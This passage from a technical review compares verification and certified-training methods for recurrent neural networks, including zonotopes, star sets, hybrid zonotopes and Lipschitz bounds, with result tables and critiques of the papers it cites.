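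The tilt penalty is surprisingly strong. If r is the larger of a plane's changes in height across the rectangle in the two directions, tilting the plane improves the height term by at most r but adds 2r to the tilt term. When the weight on height is below 2/3, the best planes are therefore always horizontal, as in a box. The chosen weight is only just above 2/3, and for σ(p) tanh(q) with p and q in [0, 1], the formula still gives a horizontal lower plane. Such planes would keep little correlation, which is hard to reconcile with DeepPrism's results, so the program may scale the two terms differently from the paper.

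### DeepPrism, PROVER and RNN-Guard

Lin and colleagues tested the three verifiers on LSTMs, using one plane per bound for PROVER and DeepPrism. On MNIST they used 100 images per network and ε = 0.012. The table gives certified accuracy as a percentage, then running times, presumably in seconds per image.

| Frames | Hidden units | Layers | Certified, RNN-Guard | Certified, PROVER | Certified, DeepPrism | Time, RNN-Guard | Time, PROVER | Time, DeepPrism |
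|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 1 | 40 | 45 | 83 | 5.84 | 1.47 | 1.79 |
| 4 | 32 | 2 | 25 | 49 | 68 | 11.83 | 3.02 | 3.57 |
| 4 | 32 | 3 | 20 | 25 | 59 | 17.71 | 4.56 | 5.25 |
| 4 | 64 | 1 | 53 | 81 | 88 | 11.60 | 2.84 | 3.15 |
| 4 | 128 | 1 | 62 | 86 | 93 | 22.84 | 5.46 | 6.18 |
| 7 | 32 | 1 | 7 | 14 | 53 | 10.89 | 2.70 | 3.03 |

DeepPrism certifies the most images for every network and takes 11% to 22% longer than PROVER. RNN-Guard is the least accurate and the slowest. Its accuracy gap to PROVER ranges from 5 percentage points on the smallest network to 28 on the one with 64 hidden units.

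DeepPrism's lead over PROVER is at most 2 percentage points in the speech tests below, and between 1 and 11 points on film reviews:

| Data | Perturbation | RNN-Guard | PROVER | DeepPrism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken commands | −100 dB | 20 | 44 | 46 |
| Spoken commands | −90 dB | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| Spoken digits | −90 dB | 27 | 86 | 88 |
| Spoken digits | −80 dB | 0 | 70 | 72 |
| Film reviews | 0.05 | 51 | 77 | 84 |
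| Film reviews | 0.07 | 39 | 48 | 59 |
| Film reviews | 0.09 | 27 | 27 | 28 |

The RNN-Guard results for film reviews may be wrong. Across the first five perturbation sizes they are 51, 39, 27, 11 and 0, the same as for spoken digits. Two of the running times also match those for spoken commands to two decimal places. A copying error seems likely, so the comparison with RNN-Guard on film reviews is weak evidence.

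The comparison between PROVER and DeepPrism mostly isolates the effect of how they choose planes, because both use the same backsubstitution. But it leaves out PROVER's gradient descent, so the increase from 45% to 83% is not an improvement over PROVER at its best. When both verifiers combine several planes, Lin and colleagues find no significant difference between them, and DeepPrism takes longer.

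How a verifier divides the rectangle can matter more. For the two-layer network at ε = 0.014, DeepPrism certifies 72% of images with PROVER's four triangles, 93% with four smaller rectangles and 96% with sixteen. Sixteen rectangles take about twice as long as four. On the one-layer network with 32 units and four frames, the same changes raise the share certified only from 70% to 72%.

The results for the seven-frame network are inconsistent. The single-plane version certifies 53% at ε = 0.012, but the versions that divide the rectangle in two certify only 37% or 38% at the smaller ε of 0.011, even though the original plane is among those they can combine. Gradient descent may have failed to find the better combination, or the two tables may come from different training runs.

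The comparison with RNN-Guard doesn't isolate the effect of using a zonotope. RNN-Guard also chooses different slopes, propagates forwards instead of backwards, and computes its intervals from a zonotope and a box. The implementations differ too, which mostly affects the running times. With the same parallel planes, forward propagation and backsubstitution would give the same bounds, so much of RNN-Guard's disadvantage may come from its slopes, especially the zero gate slopes it uses when a factor can take either sign. Running PROVER's backsubstitution with RNN-Guard's planes could test this.

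### α,β-CROWN and the 2026 competition

A general-purpose verifier, α,β-CROWN, had already outperformed PROVER when Lin and colleagues called PROVER the state of the art. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, tested α,β-CROWN on the seven-frame LSTM that had been hardest for PROVER. At ε = 0.01, PROVER certified 63 of 100 images and α,β-CROWN certified 82, or 84 when it split the ranges of individual neurons. An attack found adversarial examples for two images, so no sound verifier could certify more than 98.

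Both verifiers did much worse on two LSTMs that classify small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. Shi and colleagues first removed the images that a simpler verifier could certify or an attack could break. Of the remaining 100 images per network, PROVER certified 8 for one network and 3 for the other. α,β-CROWN certified 16 and 9 without splitting, and 20 and 14 with it. Lin and Hong likewise find that linear bounds often become too loose over many recurrent steps, and that splitting tightens them.

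α,β-CROWN also uses backsubstitution with separate slopes. Its lead over PROVER probably comes from tuning the bounds on intermediate values as well as the final margin, whereas PROVER tunes only the margin. Shi and colleagues could not obtain Cert-RNN's code, and Lin and colleagues did not test DeepPrism against α,β-CROWN, so it's unclear how these verifiers compare.

The annual neural network verification competition could settle such questions, but recurrent networks were at best marginal in 2026. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list fully connected networks, convolutional networks and transformers, but no recurrent ones. Even the benchmark with time-series data uses convolutional networks to predict the remaining life of aircraft components. Two new benchmarks, on adaptive cruise control and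 on a "smart turn" task, have no published description yet, so one of them could involve recurrence. At least three entrants (α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and NNV) support recurrent networks.

α,β-CROWN won, with 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points in the regular track and all 600 in the extended track. Vibecheck came second with 2,279 and 574. Its developers wrote it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, and it combines zonotopes with several other techniques, including linear bound propagation and splitting. PyRAT, which relies mainly on zonotopes, came third with 1,814 and 478. CORA, another zonotope verifier, was sixth in both tracks.

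These rankings compare whole programs rather than just the enclosures they use. Ladner and colleagues attribute the best results to linear bound propagation on graphics cards combined with splitting. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entrant, used linear bounds with tuned slopes but no splitting. It proved 544 properties in the regular track, compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN and 1,586 for PyRAT. SuperSimple ran on fewer benchmarks and without a graphics card, so splitting doesn't explain the whole difference. Still, a verifier built on zonotopes, as PyRAT is, can prove far more properties than one that uses tuned linear bounds alone.

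## Recurrent ReLU networks: splitting cases and near-exact sets

A ReLU adds error to a zonotope only if its pre-activation p can take either sign, because otherwise the hidden unit is always p or always zero. In a vanilla RNN with ReLU in place of tanh, all the looseness therefore comes from these units.

For an uncertain unit with p between l and u, the usual zonotope rule draws two lines with slope u/(u − l). One passes through the bend at zero and the other through the two ends of the curve, which leaves a new error of −lu/(2(u − l)). Suppose p = e₁, and two hidden units compute ReLU(p) and ReLU(−p). Their difference is always p, so it lies between −1 and 1. The zonotope gives

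(0.25 + 0.5e₁ + 0.25e₂) − (0.25 − 0.5e₁ + 0.25e₃) = e₁ + 0.25e₂ − 0.25e₃,

which ranges over [−1.5, 1.5]. A verifier that treats p ≥ 0 and p ≤ 0 as separate cases gets the units (p, 0) in one case and (0, −p) in the other. The difference is p in both, so the bounds are exact.

Splitting takes more and more computation because each case can split again at the next uncertain unit. A network with 32 hidden units that reads 48 frames applies 1,536 ReLUs, so in the worst case it has 2¹⁵³⁶ sign combinations. The actual number of cases is usually much smaller, because many units keep one sign and some combinations are impossible. In the example, two uncertain units produce two cases instead of four.

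### Star sets

After a split, the verifier has to record which half it is analysing, and a zonotope alone generally can't encode that. A star set keeps the zonotope's centre and generators but adds linear inequalities that the error terms must satisfy. For example, if p = 0.5e₁ + 0.5e₂, the positive half is the same zonotope with the condition e₁ + e₂ ≥ 0.

The condition also tightens the bounds on other variables. Adding up the absolute values of the coefficients gives 2e₁ + e₂ a lower bound of −3, but under the condition its minimum is −1. Finding that minimum requires solving a linear program, whereas bounding an ordinary zonotope requires only a sum.

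*Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Star Reachability* (Tran, Choi et al., 2023) uses stars to compute the exact outputs of recurrent ReLU networks. The method splits a star in two at every unit whose input could be positive or negative. One copy keeps the unit unchanged, the other sets it to zero, and each records the matching inequality on the unit's input. If every star passes the robustness check, the network's input is robust. If a star fails, it contains real counterexamples, so the method never returns "unknown".

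They tested it on a small network that recognises speakers, with 25 random inputs of 40 coordinates. Each input repeats the same frame throughout the sequence, and the attacker can change every frame by up to 0.01 per coordinate. The slowest input shows how the cases multiply:

| Time steps | Stars | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 34 | 1.21 |
| 15 | 377 | 19.17 |
| 20 | 4,181 | 377.53 |

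These four counts are Fibonacci numbers, which grow by a factor of about 1.62 per step. If the pattern continued for 48 steps, this input would need about three billion stars. But ten of the 25 inputs needed only one star at step 20, so the running time depends heavily on how many units are uncertain. On average, the exact method was about ten times faster than RNSVerify, which unrolls the network into a large feedforward one and passes it to an optimisation solver.

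The exact results also conflict with those of an earlier verifier, RnnVerify, which had certified all 25 inputs for every length up to 20. Tran and colleagues found counterexamples for 12 of those inputs at length 20. They report that RnnVerify still certified every input when they raised the perturbation from 0.01 to 1. This suggests an error in RnnVerify or in the property it checks. Running the network on the counterexamples would show which results are right.

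### Triangles instead of cases

To avoid splitting, Tran and colleagues also enclose each uncertain ReLU in the smallest triangle that contains its graph, so the verifier carries a single star through the whole sequence. The triangle has half the area of the zonotope's parallelogram (−lu/2 instead of −lu), but it needs one new variable and three inequalities.

The remaining computation is finding the range of each pre-activation. Solving linear programs gives the tightest range the star allows. A faster method ignores the star's inequalities and uses only the interval of each variable. Only the inequalities link an uncertain unit to its pre-activation, so the faster method treats that unit as a box would. The next table compares the two methods on 25 inputs at 20 time steps. "4 + 2" means a recurrent layer of four units followed by a recurrent layer of two units, and all the networks end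 in several non-recurrent layers.

| Recurrent units | Proved, linear programs | Average seconds | Proved, fast ranges | Average seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23 | 0.08 | 23 | 0.05 |
| 2 + 2 | 9 | 91.68 | 6 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 25 | 0.13 | 24 | 0.05 |
| 4 + 2 | 18 | 14.28 | 15 | 0.33 |
| 4 + 4 | 21 | 509.02 | 12 | 0.43 |
| 8 | 17 | 10.60 | 9 | 0.07 |

Across all six networks and all lengths from 2 to 20, the linear programs proved 2,463 of 2,850 cases, while the fast ranges proved 1,978. Tran and colleagues didn't test an ordinary zonotope, which would keep part of the link that the fast ranges discard. The networks are much smaller than those in the Cert-RNN experiments, and verifying one with only eight recurrent units takes more than eight minutes per input.

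*StarV*, a later tool by Tran, Choi and colleagues, extends the method to gated networks (LSTMs and GRUs). It uses a sparse version of stars that saves memory and can drop older variables. Its tests of these networks, on MNIST, cover only two time steps. As with the vanilla RNNs, solving linear programs verifies the most inputs.

### One set for all the cases

A hybrid zonotope stores all the cases in one set. Besides the ordinary error terms, it has binary error terms that must be −1 or 1, and linear equations connect the two kinds. Choosing a value for every binary term leaves a constrained zonotope, which is a zonotope whose error terms must satisfy linear equations. A hybrid zonotope with k binary terms is the union of up to 2ᵏ constrained zonotopes.

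Ortiz, Vellucci and colleagues (2023), in *Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks*, represent one ReLU with four ordinary terms, one binary term s and two equations. For p between −1 and 1 and h = ReLU(p), their construction becomes

p = 0.5e₁ + 0.5e₂

h = 0.5 + 0.5e₁

e₁ + 1 = e₃ + s

e₁ + e₂ = e₃ + e₄ + 2s.

If s = 1, the third line gives e₃ = e₁. The fourth then requires e₂ = e₄ + 2, which is possible only if e₂ = 1 and e₄ = −1. Then p = h, and both can take any value from 0 to 1. If s = −1, the third line forces e₁ = −1 and e₃ = 1, so h = 0. The fourth becomes e₂ = e₄, and p can take any value from −1 to 0. Together, the two cases give exactly the graph of the ReLU.

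If s may take any value between −1 and 1, the equations reduce to e₁ ≤ s ≤ e₂, and the possible pairs (p, h) fill the same triangle that Tran and colleagues use. A verifier can therefore switch any unit from exact to approximate by making its binary term continuous.

The description of the set grows linearly with the number of uncertain ReLUs. Each one adds four ordinary terms, one binary term and three equations, the third of which links p to the earlier error terms. If all 1,536 ReLUs in the 48-frame network were uncertain, this would add 6,144 ordinary terms, 1,536 binary terms and 4,608 equations, which a computer can easily store. Finding the smallest margin is much harder because it requires solving a mixed-integer linear program over the binary terms, which can take exponential time. For this reason, according to *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024), hybrid zonotopes work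 only on small networks for now.

### Two carts and a controller

*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, March 2026) applies hybrid zonotopes to recurrent networks in a feedback loop. One network predicts the next state of a physical system, and another reads that state and chooses the control force. The prediction becomes the input for the next step, so any uncertainty in it carries over.

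Their method keeps the old hidden state and the new input under the same error terms and equations, so it combines only pairs that come from the same starting state. To tell which ReLUs are uncertain, it computes an interval for each pre-activation by backsubstitution. A loose interval can make the verifier treat some ReLUs as uncertain when they aren't, which adds unnecessary terms but doesn't make the final set inexact.

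The main example has two carts connected by springs and dampers. A network with four hidden units models the carts, and another with eight hidden units controls them. The starting positions vary over ranges of width 0.5 and the starting velocities over ranges of width 0.25. Steps 2 to 5 have 3, 5, 6 and 9 uncertain ReLUs, respectively, so the exact set at step 5 gains 36 ordinary terms, 9 binary terms and 27 equations. It can have up to 512 pieces.

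To limit this growth, Zhang and Xu rank the uncertain ReLUs of all layers and time steps by triangle area. They keep those with the largest triangles exact, up to a chosen limit, and replace the rest by triangles. With a limit of two, the step-5 set has at most four pieces. It has just as many terms and equations, but only two terms are binary. Zhang and Xu prove that raising the limit never makes the enclosure larger. In their plots, the exact sets lie inside the approximate ones, as they must, but the paper gives no running times or measured volumes. It shows that exact sets are possible for 12 hidden units over five steps, but not how many more units or steps the method could handle.

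The ranking also doesn't account for how the network uses each unit afterwards. The error from a large triangle doesn't matter if later weights cancel it, while the error from a small one at an early step can spread to many units. Ranking generators by length in order reduction has the same weakness.

A hybrid zonotope that relates starting states to later ones can be used to compute either set from the other. Zhang and Xu choose an unsafe region for the carts and compute every starting state that reaches it at step 5. For a classifier, the same calculation would give every perturbation that changes the prediction.

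### Splitting only the influential units

Lin and Hong use POPQORN's backsubstitution and a SHAP score to choose which units to split. The score uses gradients to estimate how much each hidden unit contributes to the score of the predicted class. The verifier splits the five uncertain units with the largest SHAP scores in order of time, because an early split can tighten the bounds at all later steps. Five levels of splitting require at most 31 splits and produce at most 32 cases.

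They tested vanilla RNNs on 50 small colour photographs cut into sequences and on 50 handwritten digits recorded as pen strokes. Every frame may move by a Euclidean distance of up to ε, so their radii aren't comparable with the ℓ∞ radii in earlier sections. The test raises ε from 0.005 in steps of 0.001 until the basic verifier fails, then tries refinement at that ε. The table shows how many of the failed inputs refinement certified:

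| Data | Time steps | ReLU, 16 units | Tanh, 16 units | ReLU, 64 units | Tanh, 64 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 8 | 24 of 43 | 35 of 50 | 32 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Photographs | 32 | 18 of 50 | 16 of 50 | 12 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| Pen strokes | 30 | 20 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| Pen strokes | 45 | 5 of 50 | 16 of 50 | 3 of 50 | 6 of 50 |

Refinement generally recovers fewer inputs on longer sequences, because the same few splits remove a smaller share of the accumulated error. The basic verifier has usually succeeded at an ε only 0.001 smaller, so a slight improvement can be enough to recover an input. The number of recovered inputs therefore doesn't measure how much larger the certified radius becomes.

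A single split helps a tanh less than it helps a ReLU. On [−1, 1], the ReLU's new error is 0.25, and splitting at zero removes it. With the chord rule, the tanh's new error is 0.082, and the same split only halves it, to 0.041. Neither half contains zero in its interior, so the verifier can't split that unit at zero again. For the same reason, it never splits a tanh range such as [1, 5], although straight lines fit the function poorly there.

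Even so, tanh networks with 16 units benefit more than ReLU ones. Across all sequence lengths tested, refinement certified 49% of the failed inputs for tanh and 33% for ReLU. The order reverses with 64 units, to 20% for tanh and 27% for ReLU. Lin and Hong suggest that in a narrow network a few influential units can determine the margin, so tightening them is enough even if they don't become exact.

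Refinement always takes longer than the basic verifier, and always adds more time for tanh than for ReLU. After a split, a ReLU is a known line in each half, but a tanh needs new bounding lines. Computing the SHAP scores takes about the same time for both activations and is done only once per input.

For LSTMs, Lin and Hong split at the point that minimizes the total area between the bounding lines, and this point need not be zero. With 32 hidden units, refinement certified 14 of the 16 inputs that had failed certification at one time step, 23 of 34 at two, 18 of 50 at four and 8 of 50 at seven.

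After splitting, the published formulas use the correct line for the chosen half but still minimise over all perturbed inputs, including those in the other half, so the bound can get worse. Suppose the margin is 0.4 + ReLU(p), with p between −1 and 1, so its true minimum is 0.4. Before the split, the lower line 0.5p gives a bound of −0.1. In the positive half, the line is p, and minimising over the full range gives −0.6. Adding the condition p ≥ 0, as a star set does, would give 0.4. The method also compares a separate bound for each class, so bounding the margin directly might certify some inputs without splitting.

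### One sensitivity bound for the whole network

All these methods must be rerun for every input, but a Lipschitz constant applies to all inputs. It is a number L such that the output never moves more than L times as far as the input, in Euclidean distance. If the correct class's score leads a rival's by m, the input must move at least m/(√2 L) before the prediction can switch to that rival. The √2 arises because one score can fall while the other rises.

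*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation* (Hamelbeck and Schiffer, 2025) computes an upper bound on L for tanh RNNs. The slope of tanh always lies between 0 and 1, and the paper's method, RNN-SDP, expresses this as a quadratic inequality for every hidden unit at every time step. It then solves a semidefinite program to find the smallest L that can be proved from these inequalities. The bound also covers errors in the initial hidden state.

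They tested it on 100 networks that predict the water levels in three tanks. For a single time step, the average bound was less than 1% above the largest sensitivity that a gradient search could find. For long sequences of up to 100 steps, it was about 30% above. They had trained the networks so that W_h always shrinks the hidden state, which keeps L from growing without limit as the sequence gets longer.

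The paper doesn't compare RNN-SDP with a box or zonotope verifier. It uses intervals only to narrow the range of slopes for each tanh, which lowers the bound by 1.1% on average. The intervals cover all normalised inputs, so many probably contain zero, where tanh is steepest. Intervals around one slightly perturbed input would be narrower and might help more, but the resulting bound would hold only near that input.

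A single L can be very pessimistic for the ℓ∞ perturbations in most of this work. With 48 frames of 144 coordinates, moving every coordinate by ε moves the input by a Euclidean distance of 83ε. For a margin of 1 and L = 1, the certificate covers a Euclidean distance of 0.71 but an ε of only 0.0085. L also reflects the most sensitive input anywhere, so it understates the safe radius around inputs where the network reacts less. But once L is known, certifying a new input takes only one run of the network.

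## Training recurrent networks on box and zonotope bounds

Certified training changes the network instead of the verifier. It includes the verifier's bounds in the training loss, so the trained network is easier to certify.

### A loss built on the worst case

Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss. If the correct class leads rival i by a margin mᵢ, the loss for one input is

ln(1 + Σᵢ e^(−mᵢ)).

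Certified training also computes this formula with each margin replaced by its lower bound over the enclosure. The result is an upper bound on the loss of every perturbed input. Training then minimises

(1 − κ) × ordinary loss + κ × worst-case loss,

where κ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose there is one rival, the margin is 2 for the unperturbed input, and its lower bound is −1. The ordinary loss is 0.127 and the worst-case loss is 1.313, so with κ = 0.5 the total is 0.720.

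Training can raise the lower bound by making the network less sensitive or by finding weights that give a tighter enclosure. With boxes, tightening the enclosure restricts what the network can do. In the rotating example, each step shrinks the hidden state by a factor of 0.9, but the box grows by a factor of 1.273. To stop the box from growing while keeping the rotation, training would have to lower the 0.9 to 0.707. The network would then retain only 6% of its hidden state after eight steps, instead of 43%. A zonotope is exact in this example, so training on zonotopes wouldn't have to lower the factor to tighten the enclosure.

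### Box-trained LSTMs

The first certified training of LSTMs for text, in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, used boxes around each word's permitted substitutes. The boxes start at zero size and gradually widen to full size during training. For a convolutional network, using full-size boxes from the start lowered certified accuracy by 5 percentage points.

The method also learns a layer that transforms the word vectors before the verifier computes the boxes, so that each box fits the substitute words' vectors more tightly. Without this layer, the convolutional network never exceeded 52.2% certified accuracy on the development data.

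The LSTM results on 1,000 test reviews are:

| Training | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.9% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, with random substitutions added to the data | 33.0% | 0.0% |
| Box | 64.7% | 63.0% |

The true robust accuracy of the box-trained LSTM lies between 63.0% and 64.7%, so loose bounds in the final check lower its certified accuracy by at most 1.7 points. The convolutional network has a certified accuracy of 74.2%. The paper suggests that bounds get looser along an LSTM's long chain of computations. If so, this must reduce robustness mainly during training, because the attack also succeeds more often against the trained LSTM than against the convolutional network.

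One epoch (a pass through the training data) takes two to four times as long as in ordinary training. The convolutional network's accuracy on unperturbed reviews falls from 89% to 81%, and the network doesn't fit its training data well either. The paper suggests tighter bounds as one possible remedy.

### Training with Cert-RNN's bounds

Du and colleagues tried tighter bounds on vanilla RNNs with 32 hidden units. They compared box training with training on bounds from Cert-RNN, and measured average certified radii on 500 test inputs per task:

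| Task | Ordinary training | Box training | Cert-RNN training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.0207 | 0.0219 | 0.0224 |
| Toxic comments | 0.0332 | 0.0428 | 0.0436 |
| Web addresses | 0.0361 | 0.0702 | 0.0730 |

Training on box bounds nearly doubles the radius for web addresses but increases it by only 6% for film reviews. Training on Cert-RNN's bounds increases the radius by another 2% to 4%, but the resulting networks are one percentage point less accurate than the box-trained ones on all three tasks.

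The extra gain of 0.0008 from Cert-RNN training is too small to mean much, because it is smaller than a discrepancy in the paper's own results. For the box-trained network on toxic comments, the paper gives a radius of 0.0416 in one place and 0.0428 in another, perhaps because one is a median and the other a mean.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of zonotopes either, because the training propagates "interval bounds obtained by Cert-RNN" through the network. If the program reduces the zonotope to intervals at every step, it discards the correlation that zonotopes are meant to keep. Du and colleagues attribute the gain to more accurate intervals for the tanh, but a box already gives the exact interval for a single tanh, so any advantage would have to come from correlation carried across several operations.

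### RNN-Guard's training

Zhang and colleagues train on InterZono, their combination of a zonotope and a box, with every frame perturbed. They compare the result with several other training methods. Adversarial training adds inputs found by an attack called PGD (projected gradient descent) and uses no bounds. POPQORN and Cert-RNN training use bounds, but for one perturbed frame at a time. The verifier in the final check perturbs every frame by up to 0.03. For film reviews and networks with 32 hidden units, the results are:

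| Training | LSTM, certified | LSTM, ordinary accuracy | LSTM, seconds per epoch | Vanilla RNN, certified | Vanilla RNN, ordinary accuracy | Vanilla RNN, seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.41% | 75.24% | 9.4 | 0.00% | 75.00% | 3.7 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 0.65% | 75.95% | 152.7 | 49.82% | 73.41% | 45.7 |
| POPQORN | 0.97% | 74.77% | 460.8 | 0.02% | 76.01% | 138.7 |
| Cert-RNN | 0.69% | 74.61% | 14,392.9 | 0.00% | 76.29% | 245.1 |
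| RNN-Guard | 65.29% | 73.94% | 3,486.6 | 65.29% | 67.58% | 40.7 |

RNN-Guard lowers the LSTM's ordinary accuracy by 1.3 points and the vanilla RNN's by 7.4 points. On Yelp reviews, the LSTM's accuracy also falls 7.4 points, from 79.83% to 72.39%.

The two methods train against different attackers, so the gap between 0.69% and 65.29% doesn't measure the difference between the enclosures. A fair comparison would perturb every frame and train once on plain zonotopes and once on boxes, but Zhang and colleagues report neither run.

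The Cert-RNN baseline may also have failed to train properly. Under a PGD attack on all frames, the normally trained vanilla RNN classifies 26.46% of reviews correctly, but the one trained with Cert-RNN classifies only 1.69% correctly. Training against single-word changes is unlikely to make a network more fragile than having no defence, and in Du and colleagues' own tests Cert-RNN training increased the certified radii.

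RNN-Guard's certified figures conflict with another result in the same paper. Zhang and colleagues also ran AdaptiveAutoAttack, a tool that searches for an effective combination of attack algorithms and loss functions. On the LSTM with 32 units, only 56.80% of the film reviews survived the attack, although RNN-Guard had certified 65.29%. For a vanilla RNN on toxic comments, 36.56% survived and 76.41% were certified. If the certificates are sound, the surviving share can't be lower than the certified share on the same inputs, but it is lower for all eight networks they attacked.

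Zhang and colleagues don't discuss the conflict. The attack may have exceeded the permitted radius or used different inputs, or some certificates may be false. False certificates are a serious possibility because their published formula for InterZono's box is unsound. Until someone resolves the conflict, the 65.29% is weak evidence of robustness.

### What zonotope training costs

For the LSTM on film reviews, an epoch of RNN-Guard training takes about 370 times as long as an ordinary one, and an epoch of Cert-RNN training takes about 1,500 times as long. Cert-RNN is probably slower because it needs a separate zonotope for each word that the attacker might change. On Yelp, with an LSTM of the same size, an epoch takes almost 13 hours with RNN-Guard and 140 seconds with ordinary training.

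Memory is also a limit, because training normally stores the growing zonotope at every time step. Cert-RNN training ran out of time or GPU memory on the 64-unit LSTM and GRU for film reviews and on all four Yelp networks.

Vanilla RNNs take much less time to train this way. For the 32-unit RNN, RNN-Guard takes 11 times as long as ordinary training, slightly less than PGD training. Box training of LSTMs takes two to four times as long as ordinary training, but is still far faster than zonotope training, even allowing for differences in data and hardware.

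### The paradox of certified training

The extra computation would be easier to justify if tighter bounds reliably produced better networks. In feedforward networks they often produce worse ones. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, trained the same image classifiers with different enclosures, then certified each with the enclosure used in its training. The table shows certified accuracy as a percentage:

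| Images | Network | Box | Zonotope (DeepZ) | DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Fully connected | 74.0 | 64.2 | 57.3 |
| MNIST digits | Convolutional | 86.8 | 69.8 | 70.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | Fully connected | 40.4 | 35.0 | 30.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | Convolutional | 52.0 | 34.0 | 31.5 |
| SVHN house numbers | Convolutional | 28.9 | 24.5 | 23.4 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Convolutional | 29.0 | 22.8 | out of memory |

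On a network with ordinary training, the order is the opposite, and boxes certify the least.

If one enclosure is always tighter than another, it certifies at least as many inputs for any given weights, including the best weights for the looser enclosure. A perfect optimiser could therefore never do worse with the tighter enclosure, so when training with it gives worse results, the optimiser must have failed to find good weights. Jovanović and colleagues name two properties of the loss that make those weights hard for gradient descent to find.

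The first is discontinuity. For example, suppose a network with one weight w computes ReLU(x + w) + 1 for x between −1 and 1. DeepPoly's lower line for the ReLU depends on whether more of the ReLU's input interval lies above or below zero. The lower bound on the output is therefore 1 when w is slightly below zero and close to 0 when w is slightly above zero. The gradient on either side does not reflect this jump.

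To test this, Jovanović and colleagues widened the boxes by extending every interval by 2 on each side before each ReLU. Certified accuracy on MNIST was 73.4%, compared with only 24.9% for a version with tighter intervals but many jumps. Looseness also hurts, since extending the intervals by 5 reduced certified accuracy to 13.4%.

Zonotopes don't have this problem with ReLUs, because the slope u/(u − l) changes smoothly as the sign of a unit's input becomes certain. But their bounds depend on the weights in a complicated way, a problem called sensitivity. If training shifts the first layer's weights by δ, box bounds change as piecewise linear functions of δ, while zonotope bounds are ratios of polynomials in δ, because every slope is a ratio of earlier bounds. For a network with three ReLU layers of 100 units each, the degree of these polynomials can reach 18 million in the worst case. Such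 functions can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

### Later replies

One response is to smooth the loss by averaging it over small random changes to the weights, as Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) do in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*. They prove that this removes jumps in the loss and makes poor local optima shallower. Their faster method averages the gradients at two randomly shifted sets of weights.

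On a small convolutional network for MNIST with ε = 0.1, smoothing raises the certified accuracy of DeepPoly training from 90.04% to 91.88%, above the 91.23% of ordinary box training. On a larger network for CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255, smoothed DeepPoly training reaches 54.91%, compared with 45.36% for boxes and 53.81% for the best method that combines boxes with attacks. Balauca and colleagues certify all these networks with the same complete verifier, which is fairer to methods that train with loose bounds than certifying each network with its own training bounds.

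Smoothing doesn't always remove the paradox. With larger perturbations, the small network still had the highest certified accuracy when trained on boxes. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, for example, it reached 77.23% with boxes and 74.28% with DeepPoly and the slower smoothing method. DeepPoly also takes too much computation for the largest networks trained on boxes, which remain ahead on CIFAR-10 at 63.24%.

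Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2024) train feedforward networks directly on zonotopes in *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification*, whereas earlier zonotope training used the enclosure only to find one worst case. Their loss also penalises the size of the output zonotope and gives each possible output its own gradient, which can point towards the zonotope's centre. They report performance competitive with other robust training methods, and the resulting networks can be verified without splitting into cases.

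Boxes remain the usual choice for training in 2026. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) attributes this to their favourable optimisation properties, and Melis and colleagues write that all recent state-of-the-art methods are built on boxes. Verification after training can still use tighter bounds. Krukowski and colleagues recommend affine arithmetic for evaluating networks, although they acknowledge that box training has given the best results.

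### Does the paradox hold for recurrent networks?

Nobody seems to have directly compared training recurrent networks on box bounds with training them on zonotope bounds. The closest experiment is in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020), which trains an LSTM to classify short film reviews in which up to six words may be replaced by synonyms. Box training certifies 76.2% of test reviews on average over five runs. A tighter method, which takes its intermediate intervals from boxes but bounds the final result by backsubstitution, certifies 76.6%. The standard deviations are 1.67 and 1.42 points, so the difference could easily be chance. The tighter bounds did no visible harm here, but the method uses no zonotopes.

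Recurrent networks may behave differently. Cert-RNN's tanh rule is continuous, but its product rule for LSTMs is not, because the gate's slope drops to zero as soon as the tanh's argument can be negative. Training an LSTM on these bounds would involve both jumps and high sensitivity.

Boxes may also lose some of their advantage in recurrent networks. Jovanović and colleagues measure sensitivity by changing only the first layer's weights, but a recurrent network uses the same W_h at every step. Without the tanh, increasing every entry of |W_h| by 1% would make its contribution to the box radius 61% larger after 48 steps. A useful experiment would be to train the same LSTM on boxes, zonotopes and InterZono against the same attacker, then check all three networks with one sound verifier.
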